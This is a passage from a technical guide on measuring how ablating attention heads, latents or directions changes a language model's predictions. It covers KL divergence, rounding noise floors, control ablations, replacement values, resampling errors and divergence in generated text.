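The comparison should use the softmax of the raw logits, because text-generation software often adjusts the distribution before it picks a token. A top-k filter sets the probability of every token outside the k most likely to zero, which makes KL infinite if the filter removes a token from the ablated model's distribution but not from the intact model's. A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared.

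The temperature should be the same for both models and reported with the results. Using a temperature of 2 for both reduces the KL in the running example from 0.023 to 0.0055, although neither model has changed. Total variation also depends on temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, each distribution concentrates on its top token, so mean total variation approaches the share of positions where the two models' top tokens differ, as Felicio notes.

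### Why the order of addition changes the logits

Two runs can match in all these ways and still give slightly different logits, because computers round sums and the result can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

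Most language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that stores 7 bits of each number's digits, compared with 10 in FP16, also a 16-bit format, and 23 in 32-bit arithmetic. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16 the result is about 1.008 or exactly 1, depending on the order, while in 32-bit arithmetic both orders give the same result. A language model adds thousands of products to compute each logit, and many more in the layers before it.

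Yuan and colleagues attribute the varying order to the scheduling of the processor's parallel threads. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from an AI company, quotes their explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gave identical results to the last bit. Batch size is what usually changes the order. Each GPU core can add up a whole row by itself when there are many rows to process. With few rows, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds their partial results.

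The post's explanation also fits the data from Yuan and colleagues, who varied the batch size and the number and type of GPUs. If the explanation is right, running the intact model twice under identical conditions will normally give a divergence of zero, so it won't measure rounding error.

The effects on free generation are large. Thinking Machines gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, and got 80 different replies. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. This software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test with an 8-billion-parameter model.

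Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 settings: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the settings in BF16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. On a larger mathematics benchmark, more than 90% of that model's answers diverged between settings in BF16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit.

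These figures overstate the problem for a comparison on forced text, because they include drift. If two runs had an independent 0.1% chance of choosing different tokens at each position, 90% of their 2,300-token answers would differ somewhere. Under teacher forcing, the same runs would have a top-1 agreement of 99.9%.

### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the divergence that remains when the intact model is compared with itself. Measuring it takes three runs on the same forced text:

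1. Run the unmodified intact model and save its distributions.
2. Run it again with the ablation code installed but switched off, for example by multiplying each head's output by 1 instead of 0.
3. Run it once more with a different batch size.

The second run tests the ablation code. To reach the output of a single head, the code may have to split an operation that the model normally performs in one step, and the replacement may round differently. If everything else matches, the KL should be zero and the agreement 100%. Any other result points to a change in the arithmetic or an error, such as leaving dropout on, which randomly zeroes activations during training.

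Rounding can still affect the real comparison even if the second run gives zero. When an ablation changes the numbers in one layer, however slightly, every later layer has different numbers to round, and the new rounding errors add to the ablation's direct effect. The third run gives a rough idea of the size of these errors, because changing the batch size also changes rounding throughout the network.

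Published comparisons of a model with itself give some idea of what to expect. Several are in *Perplexity*, the documentation for llama.cpp's measuring program.

| What differed between the two runs | Mean KL (nats) | Top-1 changes |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 or FP16 format, Llama 3 8B (llama.cpp) | 0.000025 | 0.26% |
| FP16 model and its own saved predictions, Llama 3 8B (llama.cpp) | 0.00055 | not given |
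| Two programs running one model (Modular) | 0.0007–0.0012 | not given |
| Training and generation software (Thinking Machines) | about 0.001 | not given |
| Two ways of computing the same operations (Felicio) | not given | 0.20% |
| *For comparison:* 8-bit quantisation, Llama 3 8B (llama.cpp) | 0.0014 | 2.3% |

Modular's figures are sample output from three short prompts, and Felicio's 0.20% is only about 2 of 1,024 positions. Still, switching software can change a model's predictions nearly as much as 8-bit quantisation does. An ablation with a mean KL of 0.001 may well have an effect, but an experimenter who ran the intact and ablated models in different programs could not tell.

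The noise floor may be higher in mixture-of-experts models, in which a router chooses a few experts for each token. In the two that Felicio compressed, the router logit of the last expert chosen was typically only 0.05 to 0.08 higher than that of the first one rejected, so a small rounding error can send a token to different experts. When she rounded the weights to 8 bits, changes in routing accounted for 48% to 66% of the top-1 changes.

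Subtracting the noise floor from the ablation's result is roughly right for mean KL if both disturbances are small and unrelated, because KL is then about half the variance of the logit changes, and the variances of unrelated changes add. Top-1 change rates do not add in this way. Suppose noise alone gives a KL of 0.0009 and the ablation alone would give 0.0016, for a total of 0.0025. If the top-1 change rate is 0.4 times the square root of KL, it is 1.2% for the noise, 1.6% for the ablation and 2.0% for both. Subtracting 1.2% from 2.0% gives 0.8%, half the ablation's true rate.

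### Ties between 16-bit logits

The gaps between the values BF16 can represent grow with the size of the number. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring values are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.04 and 19.97 both become 20. When two tokens tie for the highest logit, the software has to pick one as the top token. llama.cpp, for example, picks the one with the lower ID.

Rounding can make the top-1 token appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose the intact model gives token A a logit of 20.04 and token B a logit of 19.97. Both round to 20, and the software breaks the tie by choosing the token with the lower ID, which is B. If an ablation raises A's logit to 20.07, it rounds to 20.125 and A becomes the reported top token. The comparison then counts a change, although A was ahead before rounding in both models and the ablation increased its lead.

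One of Yuan and colleagues' examples seems to show the effect of this rounding. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, "know" got 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so greedy decoding picked "have". The first pair corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125, a single BF16 step.

In Felicio's data, the top two tokens tied exactly at 0.15% to 6.21% of greedy steps, depending on the model and text, with a median of 1.16%. If a tiny disturbance flipped half of those ties, the reported top token would change at 0.6% of positions in the median case and at 3% in the worst. Felicio found that ties accounted for most of the top-1 changes under the smallest disturbances.

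She fixed this by computing the output layer, the final matrix multiplication that produces the logits, in 32-bit arithmetic. She rescored 42 of her 54 combinations of model and text this way, and used only those to analyse margins. The conversion to 32-bit has to come before the multiplication, because tied 16-bit logits stay tied if they are converted afterwards.

A 32-bit output layer removes most ties but not the rounding errors from earlier layers. Running the whole model in 32-bit arithmetic reduces those errors too, but takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, according to Yuan and colleagues. They also propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit and was nearly as stable. Full 32-bit is still often practical for an ablation study, since teacher forcing needs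 only one pass over each text.

### The llama.cpp procedure

llama.cpp's measuring program has most of these safeguards built in. Its users mainly test quantised models, but it can also test an ablation that someone has written into the weights, for instance by setting to zero the weights that carry a head's output. The procedure has two steps:

1. Run the intact model on a text, by convention the test portion of WikiText-2, and save the token IDs and the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every scored position.
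2. Run the altered model on the saved token IDs, using the same windows, and compare its distributions with the saved ones.

The second step doesn't retokenize the text, so both models read the same tokens. The program then prints the mean, median, maximum and several percentiles of KL, along with top-1 agreement, which it labels "same top p". For a 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B, the llama.cpp documentation reports a mean KL of 0.0313 ± 0.0002 and a same top p of 91.90 ± 0.07%.

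The llama.cpp program does not enforce every condition. If the two models have vocabularies of different sizes, or the second run has a shorter context than the first, it prints an error message and continues. The saved file takes up 37 gigabytes for Llama 3, even though the program stores each log-probability as a 16-bit integer.

The FP16 version of Llama 3 8B has a KL of 0.00055 from its own saved predictions. The documentation attributes this entirely to this storage format, but the packaged code makes that doubtful. The code divides a range of at most 16 nats into 65,535 steps, so rounding to the nearest step should produce a KL of only a few billionths of a nat. The comparison of BF16 with FP16 used the same kind of file and gave a KL of only 0.000025.

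The documentation's figures come from other versions of the program, which may have handled storage differently. Batch shape could also have contributed, because the packaged code can process several windows together when it saves the intact model's predictions but processes one at a time when it replays them. Anyone using the program for a small ablation should first replay the intact model against its own file.

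### Standard errors and resampling

The ± figures from llama.cpp treat every position as an independent observation. For top-1 agreement, the formula is the usual one for a proportion:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

where $a$ is the agreement and $n$ the number of scored positions (the program divides by $n - 1$, which makes no practical difference). With 94% agreement over 10,000 positions, the standard error is 0.24 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 93.5% to 94.5%.

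As with mean KL, though, positions in the same document are not independent. An ablation that harms one prediction is more likely to harm others nearby. Felicio found signs of this in compressed and smaller models that drafted text for a larger one. In all 43 pairs of models, a calculation that treated disagreements as independent overestimated how many drafted tokens the larger model would accept, by about 2 percentage points on average. She attributes the error to disagreements clustering together, and it disappeared when she used the actual sequence of agreements.

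Even a weak correlation matters in a long document. Let $m$ be the number of scored positions in each document and $\rho$ the correlation between any two of them. The variance of a document's total is the sum of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, each $\rho$ times as large as a variance. The variance of the overall average is therefore larger than the formula assumes by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

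If the 10,000 positions come from 20 documents of 500 positions each, and the correlation is only 0.01, this factor is about 6. The standard error grows by a factor of √6, from 0.24 to 0.58 points, and the interval widens to between 92.9% and 95.1%. With 200 documents of 50 positions each and the same correlation, the standard error would be 0.29 points. Adding positions from new documents therefore reduces the uncertainty more than adding the same number from existing ones.

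The bootstrap that Park and colleagues applied to whole examples accounts for the correlation, so the experimenter doesn't need to know it in advance. Here the experimenter resamples whole documents and recomputes agreement and mean KL for each resample. This requires only three totals per document: the number of scored positions, the number of agreements and the sum of the per-position KLs. After a few thousand resamples, the standard deviation of each metric's values is its standard error, and the middle 95% of the values form an approximate 95% interval.

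The bootstrap becomes unreliable with very few documents because it can only reuse the variation in the sample. Output from llama.cpp needs extra preparation because the program joins all the text and cuts it into windows without regard to article boundaries. Neighbouring windows often come from the same article, so resampling windows would still understate the error.

When comparing two ablations, the experimenter should use the same documents for both and record the difference between them on each document. Suppose two ablations have agreements of 94% and 93% on the same 20 documents, each with a standard error of 0.6 points. Treating them as separate experiments gives the difference a standard error of 0.85 points, so a one-point gap could easily be chance. But documents that are hard for one ablated model are often hard for the other too. If the gap varies between documents with a standard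 deviation of only 0.8 points, its standard error is 0.8/√20, or 0.18 points, and a one-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

Resampling documents measures only the uncertainty from the choice of text. A claim about models in general needs several models and an interval computed across them, which is why Felicio computed hers across models or combinations of model and text. More text does not remove the noise floor either. When llama.cpp compared the FP16 version of Llama 3 8B with that model's own saved predictions, the KL was 0.000551 ± 0.000002, which is 275 standard errors above zero even though both runs used the same weights.

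## Choosing a control ablation

Suppose an experimenter zeroes ten attention heads that seem to track who is speaking in a dialogue, and measures a mean KL of 0.05 nats, far above the noise floor. The ablation changed the predictions, but this doesn't show that the ten heads are special, because any large enough disturbance changes a model's predictions. In Felicio's compression study, even random noise in the weights did so. The experimenter also needs a control ablation, which removes comparable components with no suspected role in tracking the speaker.

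Suppose the control consists of 19 random sets of ten heads, each zeroed on the same text. The chosen heads stand out if the control sets' mean KLs range from 0.002 to 0.01, but not if they range from 0.03 to 0.07. An ordinary set would have a 1 in 20 chance of giving the largest mean KL of the 20 sets. With 200 control sets that chance is 1 in 201, but with only three it is 1 in 4, so a handful of controls can't support a strong claim.

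### What the control should match

A control rules out an alternative explanation only if it matches the ablation on the property that the explanation depends on.

| Property matched | Explanation ruled out |
|---|---|
| Number of components | Removing this many of any component has the same effect |
| Layers | The effect comes from where the components are in the network |
| Positions | The effect comes from disturbing particular tokens |
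| Activation frequency | These components are active on the text and most others are not |
| Size of the change removed | Any change this large has the same effect |

Matching only the number of ablated components doesn't rule out most of these explanations. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for components that help models process stories. Some came from sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions, called features or latents, from a large dictionary. Liu and colleagues selected features that were more active on more story-like texts and ablated them together. They then measured the rank correlation between how story-like a text was and how much the ablation increased the model's prediction loss on it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.84 for the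 1,211 selected features and averaged 0.04 for ten random sets of the same size.

The selected features make up about 0.1% of those available, and most features are inactive on any given text, so ablating a random set of that size removes very little. The way the features were selected also makes them more active on stories, so ablating them removes more from stories than from other texts. That alone could explain much of the correlation, if removing any active feature increases the loss. A stronger control would use features that are equally active but follow some other property of the text, such as sentence length. The evidence was weaker for attention heads, which always produce some output. The correlation was 0.27 for 28 selected heads in Llama and about zero for two in GPT-2 Small.

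McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, matched their controls on activity. They steered Llama-3.3-70B with an irrelevant direction as it wrote, for example one representing human body positions while it answered a question about probability. The model sometimes broke off with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and started again. In 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses, it restarted and improved on its first attempt. The rate fell to 2.8% when the researchers set 26 latents to zero.

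The control ablated three random sets of 26 latents with similar activation frequency and similar average strength when active. With the same prompts and random seeds, the self-correction rate was 4.2%, not significantly different from 3.8%. Removing 26 similarly active latents is therefore not enough to reduce self-correction.

McKenzie and colleagues matched the controls using activity on unsteered responses, so the match may not hold under steering. In the steered responses where the model corrected itself, the 26 latents were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in responses without a correction. Zeroing them may therefore have removed more activity than zeroing the controls did, unless the control latents also became more active under steering. Measuring both sets on the steered responses would show whether it did. The experiment measured the rate of self-correction in free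 generation rather than KL divergence, but the same design would work on forced text.

### Matching heads too closely

Control attention heads must be chosen by other criteria, since heads have no activation frequency to match. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used John and Mary sentences like those of Zhang and Nanda. Early in training, Pythia models give the repeated name, John, a higher logit than the correct one, Mary. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model gave the correct name the higher logit on only 31.7% of prompts. Dahiya and Blondin identified 21 of its 144 heads that contributed to the error. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages raised the logit difference in favour of the correct name by 0.80.

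To test whether similar heads would have the same effect, each selected head was matched with others in its layer on six quantities. Three measure the head's attention from the end of the sentence to each of the three name mentions. The other three are the size of its output, how directly that output promotes the repeated name, and how much the information it reads at the first mention depends on which name is there.

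Such close matches can be scarce. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, each layer has eight heads, and the selected set includes three in layer 4 and three in layer 5. That leaves five candidates in each of these two layers to match to the three selected heads on six criteria.

A control head can also be matched too closely. A head that reads the same names and promotes the same answer may be another copying head. If ablating it has the same effect, the original selection missed a head, which is not evidence against copying. Dahiya and Blondin say that their set need not be unique or complete. An experimenter should therefore match the control on rival explanations, such as layer and output size, but not on the property under test.

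Matching on layer alone would improve some experiments. In the study of synergistic heads, for example, a fairer control would remove one random head from the same layer as each synergistic head.

### Comparing tasks as well as components

Another kind of control keeps the ablation the same and changes the task. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) zeroed five heads at a time in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Removing the heads they had identified for a task reduced scores on that task by up to 60%, while scores on unrelated tasks largely held up. This rules out general damage to the model as the explanation for the drop. They also found "universal" heads, whose removal reduced performance on many tasks.

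The equivalent on forced text is to compare the mean KL on one kind of text, such as mathematics, with the mean KL on ordinary prose. This comparison needs control heads too, because one kind of text can be more sensitive to every ablation. Suppose ablating the chosen heads gives 0.08 nats on mathematics and 0.02 on prose, while ablating random heads gives 0.04 and 0.01. The ratio is fourfold in both cases, so it is not evidence that the chosen heads are specialised. Ablating them just has twice the effect on both kinds of text.

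### Why random directions make a weak control

For an ablated direction, the obvious control is a random direction, but removing one usually changes much less. Take a residual-stream vector $h$ with $d$ dimensions and a random set of $d$ perpendicular unit vectors. The squared components of $h$ along them add up to $\|h\|^2$, and no direction is favoured, so each carries $1/d$ of the total on average. For $k$ of them,

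$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{squared norm removed}}{\|h\|^2}\right] = \frac{k}{d}$$

Ten random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space carry on average 10/4,096, or 0.24%, of the squared norm of the activations. The directions researchers choose to study usually carry more. If ten of them carry 20%, removing them removes 82 times as much squared norm as removing ten random ones. KL grows roughly with the square of a small disturbance, so it would also be about 82 times as large even if the model were equally sensitive to every direction. A KL of 0.05, against 0.0006 for the control, could therefore be due entirely to the larger amount removed.

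Armstrong measured this imbalance for the direction that carried the influence of a model's first yes/no answer on its second. In Gemma-2-27B, the variance along that direction on encyclopaedia text was 63 times the average over all directions. In the other instruction-tuned models, it was between 1.8 and 23 times the average. For a random direction, the ratio was usually close to 1.

His random-direction control is still convincing for some models. In the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the direction had only 1.8 times the average variance, yet ablating it removed all of the first answer's influence, while ablating a random direction removed none. The direction's larger variance is unlikely to explain that difference. In Gemma-2-27B, ablating a random direction left 94% of the influence in place, but this is weaker evidence because it removed much less variance than ablating the chosen direction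 did.

### Matching the number, the norm or the KL

Removing the same number of random directions does not ensure that the control removes as much of the norm as the original ablation. One way to match the norm is to remove more random directions. Removing 20% of the squared norm would take about 819 of them. This control would still differ from the original ablation, because it removes a little of every feature in the residual stream rather than all of a few.

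The other way is to make a change of the same length in a random direction $\hat{u}$, by subtracting $(h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{u}$ instead of $(h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$. For example, let $h = (3, 4, 0)$, $\hat{v} = (1, 0, 0)$ and $\hat{u} = (0, 0, 1)$. The ablation gives $(0, 4, 0)$ and the control gives $(3, 4, -3)$. Both move $h$ by 3, but the ablation shortens it from 5 to 4 and the control lengthens it to 5.83. Transformers typically rescale the vector to a standard length before passing it to each head or block. After rescaling, the second component, which neither change alters directly, is about 25% larger in the ablated model than in the intact model and about 14% smaller in the control.

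Later layers may also hardly use a random direction. The model's own activations can provide more realistic directions. McKenzie and colleagues ran 200 random Wikipedia article titles through Llama-3.3-70B and subtracted the average from the resulting vectors. When they steered the model with these vectors, the rate of successful self-correction was 3.6%, close to the 3.8% for latents. The same method could supply directions for a control ablation.

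Matching the norm can change how a result is interpreted. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the internal vector at the second "John" with the vector from a sentence that had a different name there. At the early checkpoint, this improved the logit difference by 0.953, and a random vector of the same norm improved it by 0.920. At the end of training, the two replacements reduced it by 4.123 and 4.126, respectively. Disrupting the original vector was enough to produce nearly all of the effect, so the early improvement is not good evidence that the new name's information corrected the model.

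The third option is to strengthen or weaken the control until its mean KL equals that of the ablation. Total damage is then equal, so the comparison is only of which positions, tokens or tasks each one affects. Because the KL is matched by design, this control can't show that the component has an unusually large effect. Matching may also require a disturbance so strong that it puts the model in a state it never normally reaches.

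In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) matched on total damage in a different setting. They zeroed random shares of the weights in one matrix at a time, in five models of about one billion parameters. Another model then checked the generated text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after damage to feed-forward blocks and 56.8% after damage to attention.

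Feed-forward and attention damage differed more clearly in the kinds of symptoms they caused than in the total number. Feed-forward damage led to more text that was vague, formulaic or off-topic, while attention damage did relatively more harm to fluency and the sound structure of words. The difference remained when Roll and colleagues compared conditions with similar symptom totals, so severity alone can't explain it.

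A control ablation should match the tested ablation in norm if the claim is that a component matters more than its size would suggest, and in mean KL if the claim is that losing the component causes a particular kind of error.

### What to put in place of the removed part

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it can be far from anything the component normally produces. Suppose a head's output along some direction is 4, 5 or 6, equally often. Replacing it with zero changes it by an average squared distance of 25.7, whereas replacing it with its mean, 5, changes it by only 0.67. In general, for an output $x$ and a constant replacement $c$,

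$$\mathbb{E}[(x - c)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(x) + (\mathbb{E}[x] - c)^2$$

The variance is the part that depends on the text. The second term comes from shifting a constant that later layers may have learned to rely on, and here it makes up 97% of the change under zero ablation. A head can therefore look important after zeroing even if its output barely depends on the text. Bair and colleagues suggest that their universal heads carry out core computations for language understanding, but their zero ablations could also have removed a constant of this kind. Mean replacement would help distinguish between these two explanations.

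Replacing a component's output with its mean can give later layers a value the component never produces. If a head outputs 0 at half the positions and 10 at the other half, its mean is 5, and later layers may respond to 5 in ways that have nothing to do with the missing information. One solution is *optimal ablation*, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024. It uses the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest average loss. In a fidelity study, the loss to minimise would be the mean KL. The resulting divergence is the smallest that any constant replacement can achieve, so it comes closer to measuring what the model loses when the component stops responding to the text.

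An experimenter can also replace the component's output with its output on a different prompt. This keeps the value realistic but brings in that prompt's content. If a head's new output comes from a sentence about Alice, the prediction may change because information about "John" was removed or because information about "Alice" was added. Dahiya and Blondin avoided this by averaging each head's output over many prompts in which no name was repeated, using many names in both orders. What the ablation removes depends on the prompts in the average, and theirs keep what sentences of this form have in common while removing what is specific to each prompt.

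Results are more convincing if they hold under more than one replacement value. Roll and colleagues repeated their analysis with weights set to their average instead of zero, and found qualitatively similar results. This is a fairly mild test, because the weights in a matrix usually average close to zero, which makes the two replacements nearly the same. Replacing a component's outputs with their average is usually a more demanding check, since those averages can be large.

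Any control ablation should use the same kind of replacement as the ablation under study. If the experimenter zeroes the heads under study but replaces the control heads' outputs with their means, the difference in KL may come entirely from the mean output, which zeroing removes and mean replacement keeps.

### Which positions to ablate

Armstrong's results for Gemma-2-27B, described earlier, showed that a direction can look essential for ordinary text when most of the damage comes from the first token. This happened partly because Armstrong replaced the component with an average that excluded the first token. Ablating every position imposed that average on the first token too, although its own value was about 27 standard deviations of the ordinary values away.

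Other models had the same problem. Ablating every position raised perplexity by 44% in Qwen3-4B, 81% in Qwen3-32B and 86% in Qwen3-1.7B. Sparing the first token reduced these increases to between 0.2% and 1.3%. It also reduced the drop in MMLU accuracy in Gemma-2-27B from 23 percentage points to 1.7.

Other ways of limiting the damage worked less well. Armstrong tried weaker ablations over fewer layers, but the best setting that still removed most of the first answer's influence left Gemma-2-27B's perplexity at 3.9 times its normal value. He also tried sparing every position whose vector was more than ten times the median length, which left perplexity at 2.6 times normal. The first token's vector in this model is only about ten times as long as a typical one, so it probably fell below the threshold in some layers.

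It is hard to predict which models the ablation will damage. In Qwen2.5-14B, the first token's value was about 300 standard deviations from the replacement, yet perplexity rose by only 8%. Across the 19 instruction-tuned models, this distance did not correlate with the damage. The damage correlated more strongly with how closely the ablated direction aligned with the one along which ordinary text varies most (rank correlation 0.73).

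If every text starts with the same token, an experimenter can leave that token intact without preserving any relevant information. The first token can attend only to itself, so its internal vector is identical in every text and can't encode anything about what follows. It is sensible to run the ablation both with and without the first token and report both KLs. If they are similar, the choice doesn't matter, but if the KL is much lower when the first token is left intact, the higher KL mostly measures damage to the attention sink.

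The control should cover the same positions as the ablation, but that isn't always enough. The direction under study may overlap with the attention sink's unusual values at the first token when a random direction doesn't. The first token then creates a difference between the two ablations even though both include it. Leaving the first token intact in both avoids this.

An ablation that spares the first token can still do harm. In Qwen3-1.7B, sparing it kept the rise in perplexity to 0.3%, but 40% of the model's answers to single yes/no questions still changed, even though there was no earlier answer to influence them. The direction apparently also carries part of the model's general tendency to answer yes or no. Perplexity on encyclopaedia text would not reveal this, so the forced text should include the kind of text where the component might matter.

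### Selecting components on separate text

If an experimenter ablates many components and keeps those with the largest measured effects, chance will have inflated some of the measurements. Suppose a model has 576 heads, and ablating any one of them gives a true mean KL of 0.010 nats. On a small sample of text, each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.002 nats. The ten heads with the highest measured KLs will average about 0.015 nats, 50% above the true value. On new text, the same ten heads will average 0.010 nats.

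A random control scored on the same small sample doesn't solve this problem. The control heads weren't chosen for their high scores, so their average stays near 0.010, and the selected heads appear to have a 50% larger effect. Both groups have to be scored on text that wasn't used in the selection.

Liu and colleagues chose their components using a large collection of texts labelled by a language model, and tested them on 394 other texts labelled by people. Armstrong split his topics, such as chess and yoga, into two halves. He chose layers, heads and directions using one half and scored the ablations on the other.

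McKenzie and colleagues chose their 26 latents using the same 38 prompts on which they first measured self-correction. They then tested the latents on 20 new prompts about subjects such as biology and history. The self-correction rate on these was 5.0% without ablation, and ablating the latents reduced it by 30–45%, so the original reduction of 27% was not just a result of how the latents were chosen.

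To select heads, Bair and colleagues zeroed many random subsets of heads and recorded the accuracy each time. They then estimated each head's contribution with a linear regression that assumes only a few heads have a large effect. This took up to 50 times fewer evaluations than a search that removes one head at a time. The regression treats the effects of heads as roughly additive, so it can misjudge heads that compensate for one another.

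They identified the mathematics heads from 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and scored them on the full dataset. An accuracy near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the estimates for individual heads are likely to be noisy. The full dataset may also contain the questions used for selection. Better evidence comes from Arithmetic, a separate dataset, where removing the same heads also greatly reduced scores.

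Replacement values also need to be computed on separate text, because an average over the scored prompts contains information about those prompts. Dahiya and Blondin screened heads on one set of prompts, ranked the remaining heads on a second, computed the average outputs on a third and measured the effect on a fourth. The last two sets shared no names or sentence templates.

Separating templates matters because prompts built from the same sentence are almost copies of each other. A head that responds to the phrase "went to the store" could pass a test on new names but fail on any other sentence. However, separating templates leaves few independent groups to score. Dahiya and Blondin had only three or four templates for this experiment, so even their intervals that allow for shared templates are uncertain. For natural text, the equivalent precaution is to split the collection by document,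 so that passages from the same article never appear in both the selection and scoring sets.

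## From next-token differences to generated text

People use language models mostly to generate text, so an experimenter often wants to know what an ablated model would write by itself. Teacher forcing shows exactly what the model would write up to a certain token, but gives only indirect evidence about what it would write after that.

### The first divergent token

Suppose the forced text is the intact model's greedy reply to a prompt. At the first position of the reply, both models have only the prompt as context. If their top tokens agree, the ablated model would generate the same token under greedy decoding, so both models would have the same context at the second position too. The same reasoning applies at each later position, so the ablated model's own reply matches the intact model's until the first position where their top tokens differ. After that, the ablated model's context would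 differ from the forced text, so the rest of the forced text doesn't show what it would generate.

Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent Token Metrics*, used this fact to define two measures for compressed models. The first divergent token metric is the number of tokens in the reply before the first change. The second, the share of divergent tokens, includes every change. They interpret it as how often someone would have to correct the compressed model during decoding to make it reproduce the text. An agreement of 97.5% over 200 tokens means the model needed five corrections, but we can't infer from it what the model would have written without them.

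The share of positions where the top token changes also cannot exceed the ablated model's average surprisal, in bits, on the intact model's reply. Where the top token changes, the ablated model gives the intact model's token a probability of at most one half, which is a surprisal of at least one bit. If the average is 0.1 bits, the top token can change at no more than 10% of positions.

First divergence is very sensitive to small alterations. Deiseroth and colleagues report that an 8-bit version of Llama-2-7B had almost the same perplexity as the original (5.505 against 5.472) and almost the same average benchmark score, but its greedy output diverged from the original's after 36 tokens on average. In a test closer to ablation, they removed 0.1% of the weights in a component, choosing either the smallest weights or random ones. They could tell the two cases apart using first divergence, but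 using perplexity they could do so no better than chance.

They also used first divergence to choose which 150 components of the 7-billion-parameter model to store in 8 bits. This gave an average of 72 matching tokens, compared with 54 when they chose by perplexity on the original model's replies. Both versions had a perplexity of about 5.49 on ordinary text. The comparison somewhat favours first divergence, because they used it both to select the components and to score the result.

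This sensitivity means that rounding can also cause a first divergence. In the Thinking Machines experiment described earlier, 1,000 greedy replies from one unaltered model began to differ at the 103rd token. Experimenters should therefore also measure the first divergence between two runs of the intact model, and check the margin at each first divergence.

### How long two replies match

If the top token changes at each position with probability $c$, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ tokens all match is $(1-c)^n$. With 99% agreement, the chance for 100 tokens is

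0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The chance of generating 100 tokens without a change is 90% at an agreement of 99.9% and 8% at 97.5%. If $c$ is the fraction of positions where the top token changes, the average number of tokens before the first change is $(1-c)/c$, or 99 at an agreement of 99%. By the same formula, the 36 tokens for 8-bit Llama-2-7B correspond to changes at about 2.7% of positions. llama.cpp's documentation gives a similar figure of 2.3% for an 8-bit Llama 3 8B, though the models and texts differ.

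These estimates can be badly wrong when changes are not independent. Suppose 100 replies of 100 tokens each contain 100 changes in total, so that agreement is 99%. Assuming independence, about 37 replies would match in full. The actual number could be anywhere from 0, if each reply contains one change, to 99, if all the changes fall in a single reply.

Changes usually cluster, which makes long matches more common than the formula predicts. For example, if half the replies come from easy prompts with no changes and the other half have changes at 2% of positions, 57% of the replies match in full. An experimenter with the forced-text results doesn't need the formula, because the same pass shows where each reply first changes. The useful summary is the share of replies still identical after 10, 50, 100 and 500 tokens.

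### Evidence from speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model, and the speedup depends on how often two models agree. A faster draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them all in one pass. Under greedy decoding, the target accepts the proposed tokens before the first one that differs from its own most probable token. It replaces that token with its own, discards the rest, and the draft model starts again from there.

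Felicio tested whether measurements on forced text can predict how many proposed tokens the target accepts. She used 43 pairs of target and draft models on school mathematics problems. In 23 pairs the draft was a compressed copy of the target, and in the other 20 a smaller model from the same family. None of the drafts was an ablated model in the sense used here.

| What she predicted, and from what | Mean error, compressed copies | Mean error, smaller models |
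|---|---|---|
| Top-1 change rate, from total variation | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Top-1 change rate, from KL calibrated on the same task | 9.3% | 12.5% |
| Top-1 change rate, from KL calibrated on the target's full set of reference texts | 16.6% | 43.5% |
| Acceptance, from total variation, assuming independence | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Acceptance, from the actual sequence of agreements | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Under the independence model, the expected number of accepted tokens in a round of $k$ is $a + a^2 + \dots + a^k$, where $a$ is the agreement rate. With 90% agreement and four tokens per round, that is 3.10 out of 4, or 77%. As noted earlier, this calculation overestimated acceptance for every pair because disagreements cluster.

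Clustering makes long matches more common but reduces acceptance. A new round begins immediately after each disagreement, so when disagreements come close together, the next one often falls on the first token of the new round, and the target then rejects the whole round. The long stretches of agreement elsewhere don't make up for this, because a round can have at most $k$ accepted tokens.

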